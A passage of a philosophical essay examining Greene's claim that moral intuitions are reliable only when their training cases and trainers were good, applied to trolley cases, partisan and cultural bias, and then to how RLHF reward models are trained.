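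The sated rat is an imperfect example of bad data, because its problem lies with the trainer, not the training cases. A closer example would be a rat that learned to avoid a lever that shocked it, and still avoids the lever after someone disconnects the current.

The joke also assumes that pressing the lever is worthwhile only for the food, so a rat who presses from duty is confused. Readers will readily grant this about rats, but consequentialists and deontologists disagree about whether killing an innocent man is wrong only because of its consequences.

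### Slavery and siblings

An invented case can be very unrealistic without looking strange. Rawls asked readers to consider a society where a majority maximises happiness by enslaving a minority. Utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total well-being, would then seem to approve of slavery. Greene replies that for this to be true, a typical owner would have to gain more happiness from owning a slave than a typical slave lost. He asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half their life to own one for the other half. If nobody would, Rawls has described a world very unlike this one, where the word "slavery" would mean something else. People's horror at actual slavery would then be poor evidence about Rawls's imagined case.

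Greene's trade fits a society with one owner for each slave, but in Rawls's example the owners outnumber the slaves. If nine people shared each slave's labour, the matching trade would be a tenth of a life in slavery for nine tenths as an owner. Most people would presumably refuse that too, though this becomes less certain as the number of owners per slave grows. Greene is probably right that no realistic form of slavery maximises happiness, but his half-and-half test does not show this for every ratio of owners to slaves.

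Greene does accept some reactions to invented cases. He thinks people's condemnation of Haidt's siblings, who have sex once and come to no harm, is "backed up by good data". Mating between close relatives tended to produce diseased offspring over evolutionary time, and societies may also have learned over historical time that sexual and sibling relationships do not mix well. The siblings' birth control removes the danger of disease, so past experience of that danger does not apply to their case. But experience also suggests that they were putting their relationship at serious risk, and birth control does not reduce that risk.

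Both stories end well, so Greene needs a reason for treating them differently. Haidt's siblings were lucky, because they could not have known beforehand that their relationship would survive. Experience of similar risks is therefore relevant to whether they chose wisely. The bystander on the footbridge takes no such risk, because the good outcome is stipulated in the case.

Greene was less sympathetic to the taboo when he discussed a different couple earlier. *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (Greene 2010), a reply he circulated as work in progress, describes a half-brother and half-sister in Britain who met as adults and fell in love. Greene supposes that both have had operations to prevent pregnancy, and asks why anyone should give moral weight to a repulsion that evolved to prevent genetic disease. His two verdicts are compatible because the British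 couple had no shared childhood and so no long-standing sibling relationship to damage. Whether the feeling's training is representative of a couple's situation depends on which dangers are present.

### Can a learned aversion extend to new cases?

Training cases never match a target case exactly, so a learner always has to extrapolate. If people can extrapolate well, the footbridge case may be less of a problem than Greene supposes. Railton's suggestion that people build causal and evaluative models of the world gives some reason to hope they can.

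*What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?* (Allman and Woodward, 2008) gives a similar account of how intuitions can be intelligent. It describes the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from several decks, some of which offer large wins but lose money overall. Healthy players react physically to the bad decks before they consciously decide to avoid them, and they learn to avoid them well before they can explain why. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region involved in processing emotion, lack this reaction and keep drawing from the bad decks for much longer, sometimes even after they realise they are losing money.

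Allman and Woodward think that moral intuitions can also draw on more information than a person can consciously weigh. They discuss the philosopher Bernard Williams's story of Jim, an explorer who must choose whether to kill one villager or let a captain kill twenty. Williams stipulates that the captain will spare the others if Jim kills the one. In real life, Jim would have to ask whether a man willing to murder twenty people would keep his promise, and whether the captain meant to draw him into further crimes. An intuitive reluctance to cooperate might reflect dangers like these, even if Jim could not list them.

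The same account does not support intuitions about the footbridge. Allman and Woodward trust an intuition when experience of similar real events has shaped it, and they conclude that this reason for trust is "unavailable" for highly unrealistic cases. They count a case as highly unrealistic even if it is physically possible, when it leaves out something that is normally present. In one example, torturing a captured terrorist is certain to reveal where a bomb is, and nobody will ever misuse torture afterwards. A person may respond to this story just as she would to real torture, and then the story adds nothing. If the special details change her reaction, nothing in her experience shows that it changed in the right way.

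People also cannot choose to react only to the details in front of them. The philosopher Frances Kamm compares cases that differ in a single feature, such as whether the drowning children she could save are near or far away. Allman and Woodward object that near and far rescues differ in many other ways in real life, and that reactions to those differences may affect her judgment without her noticing. Although Allman and Woodward defend intelligent intuition, they largely agree with Greene about unusual cases.

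One of Railton's examples suggests that intuitions are more flexible. A terrorist with a bomb is about to board a full bus, and a passenger can save everyone aboard by pushing an innocent person into the terrorist. Both die in the explosion as the bus pulls away. According to Greene, most people in Railton's informal surveys approved. The passenger deliberately pushes an innocent person to their death, as in the footbridge case, so people's judgments evidently depend on more than the push. Greene suggests that the setting may make the aversion to pushing easier to override. He adds that people's responses still depend on what happened in the past, whatever features they respond to.

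A controlled comparison is less encouraging. In a 2009 experiment described in Greene's notes, separate groups judged four versions of the footbridge case. Approval was 31% when the bystander pushed the man by hand, 33% when he used a pole, 59% when he dropped the man through a trapdoor by hitting a nearby switch, and 63% when the switch was far away. In every version, the bystander uses the man's body to stop the trolley. People who had learned a general concern about using others, and applied it consistently, should have judged the four versions alike. Physical force evidently has a large influence on these judgments, although about 40% of people objected even when the bystander only hit a switch.

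Better extrapolation could not fully solve the problem, because the training cases do not determine which rule to extrapolate. Imagine that one child learns to condemn violence itself, while another learns to condemn whatever does more harm than good. As long as violence does more harm than good, the two children condemn the same violent acts and receive the same praise. They first disagree about the footbridge case, and no earlier feedback favoured either rule. This supports the complaint in *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* that philosophers must still give reasons to trust an intuition, even if sophisticated learning produced it.

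### Does the argument assume that only consequences matter?

The example of the two children also shows a gap in step 4. Training cases only have to resemble the target case in the respects that matter for the judgment, but Greene assumes that the difference in consequences makes ordinary violence unrepresentative of the footbridge case. A deontologist may say that an ordinary attacker wrongs his victim by violating the victim's rights, whatever the consequences, and that the bystander who pushes the man does the same. On this view, ordinary violence is good training for the footbridge case, and the aversion responds to what makes the push wrong.

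Berker raised a form of this objection against Greene's earlier work. Psychologists can show where some mental shortcuts fail because they usually know the right answers in logic and probability, but in ethics the right answers are in dispute. Berker argues that nobody can dismiss emotional responses as sloppy shortcuts to the moral truth without already having a view of what that truth is. The later argument about training cases has the same problem, since nobody can count how often the aversion is mistaken in cases like the footbridge without first deciding when pushing is wrong.

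Berker thought Greene would do better to argue that deontological intuitions respond to morally irrelevant factors, such as whether a harm is "up close and personal", though he had doubts about this argument too. Kamm had imagined five people on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Someone can push the turntable to swing them clear, but it will hit and kill a bystander. Kamm judges this permissible, although the harm is close and physical, so closeness alone does not explain deontological judgments. Berker's more basic objection is that someone has to decide which factors are morally irrelevant. He thinks the argument depends entirely on this moral judgment and that the findings about the brain add nothing to it.

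Greene agrees that he needs a moral premise but denies that this makes the science useless. He draws a comparison with research showing that the defendant's race affects juries' decisions in death penalty cases. The research cannot establish that race ought to be irrelevant, but without it people might not know that the juries were being unfair. Likewise, experiments show that physical force affects judgments about the footbridge case. Nearly everyone, including deontologists, agrees that it makes no moral difference in itself whether a killer uses his muscles or a switch, so the argument does not assume consequentialism.

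The argument also supports a narrower conclusion than Greene wants. If physical force is irrelevant, people should judge the push and the trapdoor alike, but they could do so by condemning the trapdoor as firmly as the push. Greene's experiments also found that people respond to whether a death is a means to an end or a side effect, a distinction many deontologists consider highly relevant. He expects to explain this tendency away as a by-product of how the mind represents actions. But a deontologist who has an independent reason to care about the distinction need not be troubled by where the tendency came from.

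Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, turns this last point into a general objection. His example is the doctrine of double effect, the principle that an intended harm is harder to justify than an equal harm that is merely foreseen. Greene treats the doctrine as a summary of people's intuitions. Lott replies that philosophers have offered other grounds for it. Warren Quinn argued that a person who harms others as a means treats them as material for his own plans, which conflicts with an ideal of community among free and equal people. Ralph Wedgwood argued that people are more involved in the consequences they intend than in those they only foresee, so the reasons against intending bad consequences are stronger.

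Lott argues that the doctrine stands if a justification of this kind succeeds and lacks adequate support if none does, wherever the intuitions came from. On this argument the psychology is unnecessary, although Lott allows that it can expose influences, such as physical force, that people themselves consider irrelevant.

This is right about philosophers who rest their case entirely on reasons like Quinn's. But Greene is addressing the many critics of consequentialism who treat the reaction to the footbridge case as evidence in itself. Lott also concedes that a justification may be only partly convincing. Someone who finds Quinn's ideal attractive but inconclusive might let her reaction to the footbridge case decide the matter, so she has good reason to care whether she would have had the same reaction even if Quinn were wrong.

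Greene had tried a more neutral wording, which does not mention consequences, in a 2014 article that Lott discusses. He advises people to rely less on automatic responses when a problem is "unfamiliar", meaning that they lack adequate evolutionary, cultural or personal experience of it. The dispute remains, because whether the footbridge case counts as unfamiliar depends on which of its features matters morally: killing an innocent person for the benefit of others, which is familiar, or being certain that it will turn out well, which is not.

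### Does consequentialism need intuitions too?

The judgment that it is better to save five people than one also looks like an intuition. If learned intuitions are suspect in unusual cases, it is not obvious why this one should be exempt. Greene accepts that utilitarianism rests on claims that nobody can prove, such as that happiness is good and that, other things being equal, it is better for more people to be happy. He argues that these claims concern goals that apply across countless situations, whereas the aversion to pushing is a response to a type of action. He describes consequentialism as the result of applying model-based thinking to the first principles of morality.

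The distinction is useful because a general goal cannot go wrong in quite the same way as a habit. If pushing a man starts to save lives, someone who values lives can revise her view of pushing without changing her goal. But a causal model does not determine how valuable the outcomes are. A person could plan just as carefully while caring about rights as well as happiness, so model-based thinking does not lead to consequentialism without a further claim about what has value.

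The two theories don't differ in generality either. Quinn's ideal is that we should, as far as possible, treat people as existing only for purposes they can share. It could guide judgments in as many situations as the claim that happiness is good, because it isn't about pushing or any other particular type of action.

Greene's conditions also apply to general intuitions, since he says that all intuitions are learned in the relevant sense. Allman and Woodward conjecture that experience shapes intuitions about general principles less than it shapes intuitions about cases. If so, general intuitions may be free of some distortions from experience, but they also have less of the training that would make them trustworthy. People have mostly learned that saving more lives is good from situations where nobody had to be killed to do it, so the footbridge case lies outside that experience too.

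Heinzelmann (2018), in *Deontology Defended*, disputes the psychological contrast on which Greene's earlier arguments relied. She argues that the evidence is at least as compatible with the view that emotion determines all moral judgments, including utilitarian ones. Her objection is empirical and does not accuse Greene of circular reasoning. If she is right, he has less reason to think that consequentialist judgments come from a different and safer process.

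Berker raised a similar worry, and Greene replied that consequentialists judge trolley cases only by the "body count," so physical force cannot mislead them. But a judgment can also fail by leaving out something relevant. Allman and Woodward describe a patient whose emotional processing had been impaired since early life. She watched a concentration camp survivor recall how he and two other boys had promised to stay together. When one of the boys began to limp, soldiers shot him, and the other two were too frightened to protest. Asked to rate how acceptable their silence was on a scale from −5 to 5, the patient answered 2, explaining that either three people would die or just one. Unlike most viewers, she did not list guilt or shame among the survivor's strongest feelings. Her verdict may be defensible, but she reached it apparently without noticing the promise or the friendship.

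### What survives without a consequentialist premise

A more modest version of Greene's argument avoids the circularity. It compares how likely the aversion would be on each side of the dispute. Let W be the hypothesis that pushing the man is wrong even though it does the most good, and R the hypothesis that pushing is right because it does the most good. Feeling the aversion, A, changes the odds between them according to the rule

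new odds of W to R = old odds × P(A given W) / P(A given R)

Ordinary violence is wrong on both hypotheses, so if people acquire the aversion entirely from ordinary violence, their training is the same whichever is true. Suppose someone starts out thinking W and R equally likely, and had a 90% chance of acquiring the aversion on either. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so after noticing her aversion she should still think them equally likely. This calculation does not assume that only consequences matter.

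A deontologist would have to show that something in her training responded to the wrongness of using people, apart from the harm it did, for the aversion to count as evidence. Perhaps her parents understood Quinn's ideal and corrected her even when she used people harmlessly. If this made the chance of the aversion 90% if W is true and 60% if R is true, the ratio would be 1.5 and her confidence in W would rise from 50% to 60%. This reply requires that her parents were sensitive to the right values, which is Greene's other condition.

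So if the training was not sensitive in this way, the conclusion in step 6 still holds, and the aversion to pushing is weak evidence against consequentialism. It does not follow that consequentialism is true or that the bystander should push, because the urge to save the larger number is open to the same doubt. To settle the footbridge case, philosophers need arguments such as Quinn's, or arguments for adding up well-being across different people.

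The conclusion also mostly does not apply to intuitions about real violence. Allman and Woodward think philosophers should spend less time on invented cases and more on detailed histories of torture or collaboration, paying particular attention to the judgments of people who have lived through them. They give more weight to US Senator John McCain's intuitions about torture, which he had suffered as a prisoner of war, than to Vice President Dick Cheney's.

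## Whose values must the feedback match?

Disputes about abortion, capital punishment or taxes concern things that really happen, unlike the footbridge case. In these disputes, Greene mainly blames the trainer, which is largely the approval and disapproval of a person's own group.

### Me, us and them

Greene divides moral problems into two kinds. "Me vs. Us" problems set one person's interests against those of her group, as when she is tempted to steal, lie or break a promise. The group's approval is a good trainer for these problems because the people who give it also suffer from the theft or the lie. When a child snatches a friend's toy, she learns the same lesson from the friend's tears and the teacher's scolding, and it will still be right when she is an adult in the same community.

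"Us vs. Them" problems arise between groups. Groups disagree about whether individuals should give way to the community, whether to punish wrongdoers or make peace with them, and about sex and death. They also disagree about which particular people, texts and traditions to treat as moral authorities, which Greene calls their "proper nouns". On these questions, children get approval only from their own group. If a group's custom harms outsiders, those outsiders are not there to scold the child who learns it.

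Greene gives an evolutionary reason to expect this bias. Cooperation within groups evolved because it helped groups compete, so natural selection did not favour cooperating with everybody. Genes could not specify the customs of every possible group, so people evolved to learn the customs of the group they were born into. A sophisticated learning system does not correct the bias, and may pick up the group's prejudices more quickly than a crude one.

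### The lawyer and the prosecutor

In Railton's story, the defence lawyer who follows her feelings and wins over the jury is representing a client from a disadvantaged minority. As Greene retells it, she says that her client happened to be the right height and weight, then pauses before adding "and color". By pausing, she reminds the jurors that race may be affecting their judgment, without accusing them of anything.

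Greene then gives her a more skilful opponent, a prosecutor who senses the jurors' fears and prejudices and stirs them with hints. The prosecutor also obscures the evidence just enough to let those feelings take over, and the jury convicts an innocent man.

The two advocates have the same kind of skill and could have acquired it in the same way, by learning from years of verdicts what persuades juries. Verdicts reward persuasion whether or not the defendant is guilty. Greene concludes that the original story makes intuition look good partly because the lawyer who reads the jury well also happens to be in the right. An invented story can show only that a lawyer can read a jury well without being in the right. Experiments are needed to find out how often a group's influence leads people astray.

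### Following the party

In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative American students with firm political views and showed them what looked like a newspaper report about a proposed welfare policy. Some read about a generous policy that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with food stamps and help with housing. Others read about a harsh policy that paid $250 a month for at most eighteen months, without food stamps or help with housing. The report also claimed either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the policy, or the reverse.

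Students rated the policy from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Liberals gave it an average of 5.46 when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when Republicans opposed it. Neither group showed a preference for the generous or the harsh policy itself. Yet the students rated the influence of party views on their opinion at only 3.25 out of 7, compared with 5.71 for the details of the proposal.

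In a further experiment, some liberals saw either a generous or a harsh policy without any party's position, and they rated the generous one higher, at 4.75 against 3.31. Other liberals saw either a harsh policy that Democrats supported or a generous one that Republicans supported, and they rated the harsh one higher, at 5.00 against 3.20. Knowing more about welfare made no detectable difference. Conservatives showed the same reversal in another experiment, although they reported reading just as carefully when they knew the parties' positions.

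These reversals suggest that a group can lead its members away from their own values. Cohen's explanation differs slightly from Greene's. Cohen thinks people trust fellow party members to share their values, and so treat the party's position as information about what a policy involves. When liberals read that Democrats opposed a job-training programme, they were more likely to describe the jobs as menial. Such trust is often sensible, but it failed here because the experimenter had invented the parties' positions. An experiment that takes a few minutes also can't show that years of approval have trained anyone's intuitions.

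Cohen also expected party positions to have little effect where people already have a settled view of what is morally at stake. His examples, abortion and capital punishment, are both on Greene's list of controversies. Similarly, in the two-wave survey behind *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking?*, party positions moved people less on issues they considered important. This does not show that those views are independent of the group, which may have settled them years earlier.

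Later evidence also qualifies the result that content hardly matters. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, report two large experiments in which giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party positions, but getting them to think harder did not. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, a summary of the work, adds that the size of the effect varied by issue and some people may search the policy details for new signs of what their group would favour.

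### Beliefs that please the neighbours

Greene extends the argument to factual beliefs, because people can also learn that believing in climate change, or doubting it, is unrewarding "around here". In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) measured the values of a representative sample of 1,540 American adults and asked them to rate the risk from climate change on a scale of 0 to 10. The average rating was 3.15 among people who favoured social hierarchy and individual self-reliance, and 7.4 among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility.

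This gap was widest among the people who knew the most science and were best with numbers, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance explained it. In the sample as a whole, such knowledge hardly mattered. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Do people with higher levels of “science aptitude” see more risk — or less — in climate change?* reports that people less worried about climate change answered 12.6 of 22 questions correctly, and people more worried answered 12.3. But greater knowledge went with slightly more concern among the egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among the hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap between the two camps grew with knowledge. Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern for nuclear power.

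Their explanation is close to the idea of a bad trainer. One person's opinion has almost no effect on the climate, but it can lose her the goodwill of her colleagues. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City may lose it by expressing alarm, and an English professor in Boston may lose it by calling the science a hoax. Neither gets useful feedback on the belief from the physical world, but both get plenty from their colleagues. Clever people may just be better at finding reasons for what their group already thinks.

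Kahan and colleagues call this interpretation provisional, and it does go beyond their data. The correlations are weak and come from a survey, which cannot show that approval caused the beliefs or that knowledge made people disagree more. Still, the risk from climate change is a factual question with the same answer in Oklahoma City and Boston, so if local approval produces opposite beliefs in the two cities, it must be training people in at least one of them to believe something false.

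### Same-sex marriage

Social learning sometimes helps people overcome their group's biases. Railton's example, which Greene finds very plausible, is the rapid change in American attitudes to same-sex marriage. As more gay people came out, others discovered that they already had gay relatives, friends and colleagues. On this account, their intuitions changed mostly through affection and empathy, with little help from philosophical argument.

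Greene suggests that the case may be unusual. Gay people are born into all kinds of families, including hostile ones, so the conflict arose within groups as well as between them. A white couple with strong racial prejudices, by contrast, will not unexpectedly have a Black child. He suspects that attitudes would have changed much more slowly if gay people had been born only into sympathetic families.

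This is a conjecture, and having members in every family cannot be enough by itself to win a group equal rights, since women always have and it still took them a very long time. The gay case differed because people found out that they had misjudged their own relatives. This suggests that the old hostility came partly from a lack of data. Parents who thought they had never met a gay person had hardly any cases to learn from, even though their own child may have been gay.

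### Are half of all conflicting intuitions wrong?

Greene also argues that when moral intuitions conflict, they must be "wrong at least 50% of the time". This is true of the opposing intuitions but not necessarily of the people who have them. Suppose that 80 people out of 100 feel that the state may never execute a murderer, and 20 feel that it sometimes may. One of the two intuitions is false, but the share of people who are wrong could be 20% or 80%, depending on which group is right.

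Counting pairs of opponents does give a figure of one half. There are 80 × 20, or 1,600, ways to pair someone from each side, and each pair contains exactly one person who is wrong. But this method counts each person in the minority 80 times and each person in the majority only 20 times. An observer who has no idea which side is right would also expect half the people to be wrong, since 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%.

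Disagreement does limit how reliable intuition can be. If at most one answer is right, the share of people who have it cannot be larger than the largest camp. That limit is 80% in this example, 50% when opinion divides evenly between two answers, and 40% when people split 40, 35 and 25 between three incompatible answers. Intuition could therefore be fairly reliable on a question where few people dissent, but not on one that splits a country in half. A large majority does not guarantee reliability, though. If 80 people formed their views separately, their agreement would be good evidence, but if one group trained all 80 to feel alike, it adds little to the opinion of a single member.

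The argument also assumes that the intuitions contradict each other. One person may feel that a murderer deserves to die, and another that the state must not risk killing an innocent man. Both may be noticing something important, and the mistake, if there is one, may lie in how much weight they give it. Greene's final wording is more cautious and easier to defend. He says that on controversial questions, intuitions will be wrong too often for people to rely on them.

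### When both groups have good trainers

Calling a judgment "wrong" requires a standard. Greene defines a good trainer as one whose feedback matches the final judges' values, which provides no standard for disputes between groups. Suppose adults in one community praise young people for deferring to their parents about work and marriage, while adults in another praise them for making up their own minds. The children in each community grow up to live among the people who trained them, and those people approve of how they turned out, so by Greene's definition both groups of children had good trainers. Then the communities come under one government, which has to decide whether a seventeen-year-old may marry without her parents' consent.

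One answer is that the judges have changed. A shared law has to satisfy both communities, and people in each were raised with only their own community's values. This explains how the same training can serve people well within their community and badly in a dispute between communities, which is much of Greene's point. But the larger group of judges has no agreed values on the disputed question, so calling either upbringing bad requires a standard that is not just the other side's.

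The least demanding standard is that feedback must match the group's own values, but even this rules out more than one might expect. The defence lawyer won by appealing to the jurors' ideals of justice, so the prosecutor's jury presumably held the same ideals and betrayed them. The liberal students who backed a harsh policy because Democrats did went against what similar students favoured when they saw no party positions. But this standard gives no grounds for criticising a town whose people sincerely think that the defendant's life matters less than theirs.

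Trainers can also pass this test without improving, because a group's approval shapes both a child's reactions and the values by which she will later assess them. The more thoroughly the group indoctrinates her, the better her reactions will match her values. It is also often unclear whose values count as the group's. A gay son who is afraid to speak is still a member of his family, but the family's apparent values don't include his.

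### What would people think after reflection?

A more demanding standard is what a group would value if its members knew the relevant facts and had consistent views. Greene uses a similar standard when he judges the poisoned rat's training by what the rat would think if it understood the consequences. The change in attitudes to same-sex marriage also fits this standard if people who came to know their gay relatives better would not want to return to their old opinions.

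Actual reflection does not reliably lead people to agree. In the experiments by Tappin and McKay, information weakened the party's influence but effort did not, and in the survey by Kahan and colleagues, the people best equipped to reason about climate change were the most divided. Reflection probably helps most when it brings in facts or experiences that the group had not supplied.

Even ideal reflection has to start from the values people have. Members of the deferential community might learn everything about early marriages and still think family harmony matters more than a young person's choice, while their neighbours might learn the same facts and still disagree. Both views could be informed and consistent. Since nobody can carry out the whole process, each side can claim that the process would support its view.

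### Impartial, general and consistent

Railton offers criteria that do not come from any one group. He holds that moral inquiry, like scientific inquiry, aims to be impartial, general, consistent and independent of appeals to special authority. It also has to guide thought and action, and, unlike in science, harm and benefit to those affected count as reasons in themselves. He proposes these criteria to identify what counts as moral learning without first deciding which moral theory is true, but they can also be used to test trainers.

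The prosecutor's jury fails this test whatever its town believes, because it would not have convicted a man of another colour on the same evidence. A custom that rests only on a revered leader's word fails too. The test is less useful for the marriage law, because both communities can state a general rule, apply it to every family alike and point to the harm it prevents. The test doesn't settle abortion either, because people disagree about whether harm to a fetus counts.

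The criteria are not neutral between all groups. Railton says that a wide range of moral theories share them, but a community that takes its morality from scripture will object to the demand for independence from authority. People who believe they owe far more to their own kin may object to impartiality. Anyone who condemns their training has to make a moral argument that they are mistaken.

Railton has evidence that impartial evaluation is more than the custom of one culture. Eight-month-old infants prefer a puppet that hinders a troublemaker to one that helps it, and by about twenty months they notice whether someone shares rewards fairly among others. He argues that children need such judgments to predict how people will behave, because an adult who favours a child today may favour someone else later. If he is right, group approval is not the only thing that trains children's judgments,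 since they also learn from whether their expectations about people come true. This is some reason to be less pessimistic than Greene. But infants watching puppets are not taking sides against a rival group, and the prosecutor also used an accurate understanding of what other people feel.

Greene defends utilitarianism, which counts everyone's well-being equally. If tribal training is bad because it fails this standard, his diagnosis depends on a moral premise that many of the groups reject. A weaker criticism avoids the premise, as it did for the aversion to pushing. If the deferential community would have praised deference whether or not it was right, a member's feeling in its favour is no evidence that it is right. The same may be true of her neighbour's feeling in favour of independence. Both would then have reason to doubt their feelings, but that doubt would not settle which law to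 pass.

### Values that change after training

The final judge can also be the same person at a later time, as with the sated rat at its lever. For example, a woman raised in a family hostile to same-sex marriage might come to support it after getting to know her brother's partner, yet still flinch when they kiss at their wedding. Her upbringing matched the values she had at fifteen but not the ones she has now, so by her present standards the flinch is a mistake.

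A person's later values are not always a better standard for judging her intuitions. Suppose a juror promises on Monday to ignore the defendant's race. On Thursday the prosecutor's hints sway her, and convicting feels right. On Saturday she realises what he did and is ashamed. If we judge her intuition by the values she held on Thursday, the two agree and nothing went wrong. We should use her Monday and Saturday values instead, because her Thursday values depended on her not noticing how he was influencing her. The woman at the wedding, by contrast, knows exactly what changed her mind and is glad that it did. Reflection can help here in a way it could not for the two communities, because one person has held both views and can compare them.

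## How is a reward model trained, and where do the two conditions enter?

The developers of a reward model choose the training cases and decide who gives the feedback, and they can keep a record of each case and the feedback on it. They can therefore examine Greene's two conditions more directly than a psychologist can, since nobody can list the cases from which a person learned her moral intuitions or the praise and blame that came with each one.

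### Where the method came from

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Developers need a rule that assigns the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Someone who cannot write the rule can often still tell which of two attempts is better. But the robot may need thousands of hours of practice, far too many for a person to watch. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network to predict people's preferences, and the AI system learned from the predictions.

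In the experiments, contractors compared pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next piece of text on web pages, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first trained it to imitate good answers written by contractors, using about 13,000 prompts (the questions or instructions people give to a model). Contractors then ranked four to nine outputs from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model was trained to predict their choices. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 31,000 prompts, using only the reward model to score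 its outputs. Contractors preferred the outputs of a small version trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

### From choices to scores

Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Output A recommends cold water and a mild detergent, and output B recommends bleach. A rater, the person who compares the outputs, chooses A. A ranking contains one such choice for each pair of outputs, so ranking four outputs gives six choices and ranking nine gives 36.

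The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that produces a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on training with human feedback, derives it by giving each output a positive strength p. The chance that a rater prefers A is A's share of the combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), so an output three times as strong as its rival wins 75% of the time. A neural network can produce negative numbers, so developers write the strength as e^r, which is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) then gives

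P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The formula uses only the gap, so adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. A high score therefore means only that the model predicts raters will prefer the answer to lower-scored ones, which doesn't show that the answer is good.

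Training reduces a penalty, or loss, for each comparison:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen output leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. If each output had its own separate score, a step that reduces this loss would raise the chosen score by α(1 − P) and lower the rejected score by the same amount, where P is the chance the model gave to the rater's choice. As in the rule for the rat at the lever, α is the learning rate and 1 − P is the prediction error. Suppose the scores start equal, α is 0.2, and the rater chooses A. A's score then rises by 0.1 and B's falls by 0.1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A goes from 50% to 55%.

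A real reward model uses the same network weights to score all outputs, instead of storing a separate score for each. Every comparison changes those weights, so training on a comparison about wine on wool also affects how the model scores advice about coffee on silk. This is how the model can score outputs that no rater has seen, but the loss doesn't measure whether those scores are accurate.

### From scores to a trained policy

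The system that learns from the scores is called the policy. It receives a prompt and produces an output, the reward model scores the output, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. No person needs to read the outputs during this stage. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, the policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y given x) / π₀(y given x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, π is the probability the policy gives that output, and π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it. The second term penalises drift from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the policy makes an output ten times as likely as the starting model did, the output's score falls by 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23. The penalty is meant to limit overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

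Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as a popular baseline, a language model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and developers train the language model to imitate the chosen answers.

### What laboratories use now

The procedure from 2022 is now one part of a longer process. *The RLHF Book*, a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), describes three methods that developers combine in 2026 after a model's initial training on text. They give the model good answers to imitate, train it on preferences, and reward it directly on tasks where a program can verify the answer. Outsiders know little about the details. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of the process.

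Human comparisons come from paid raters and from users, for example when ChatGPT shows two answers side by side. Some raters score how much better one answer is on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. A typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and Lambert notes that much of the early data is wasted while the lab works out what it wants. The standard for a good answer can therefore change while raters are applying it.

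A language model can take the rater's place. Developers give it two outputs and ask it to explain which is better, then give a verdict. According to Lambert, these AI judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of reward models, but they are cheaper to set up, and developers use them widely for both evaluation and training. An AI judge usually learned its own standards, so Greene's two questions also apply to it.

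Written criteria, or rubrics, can guide both human and AI raters. For the 2022 study, OpenAI gave raters pages of instructions on ranking outputs as helpful, truthful and harmless. The prompt for an AI judge serves the same purpose. A rubric lets developers state a value instead of hoping that raters share it, but someone still has to interpret "helpful" when a user asks for something dangerous. Laboratories rarely publish their instructions, so outsiders mostly can't check whether the finished model follows them.

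For some tasks, a program can supply the feedback. Suppose a prompt asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase letters. Developers generate one answer from the full prompt and another from the prompt without the lowercase requirement, and a program marks the first as better if it has no capitals. The program will always detect capitals correctly, but it will also rate a dull lowercase description above a vivid one with a single capital.

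In mathematics, developers can train an outcome reward model, which predicts whether a solution is correct, or a process reward model, which marks each step. A solution whose two mistakes cancel out would get full marks if only its outcome were judged, but careful marking of the steps would catch the mistakes. If a program can check every answer directly, developers can do without a reward model, but they still have to ask whether the program checks what the final judges want.

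### Matching the parts to Greene's conditions

For a reward model, a case is a prompt with two outputs to compare. The training cases are the pairs it received feedback on, and the target cases are the pairs it has to rank afterwards, mostly outputs of the policy being trained. The trainer is the rater, which can be a person, an AI system or a program, together with whoever wrote the instructions. The final judges might be the people who use the finished system, the companies that build products on it or other people it affects. Ouyang and colleagues say that they trained their system on the preferences of a specific group, and they do not claim that this group was the right one.

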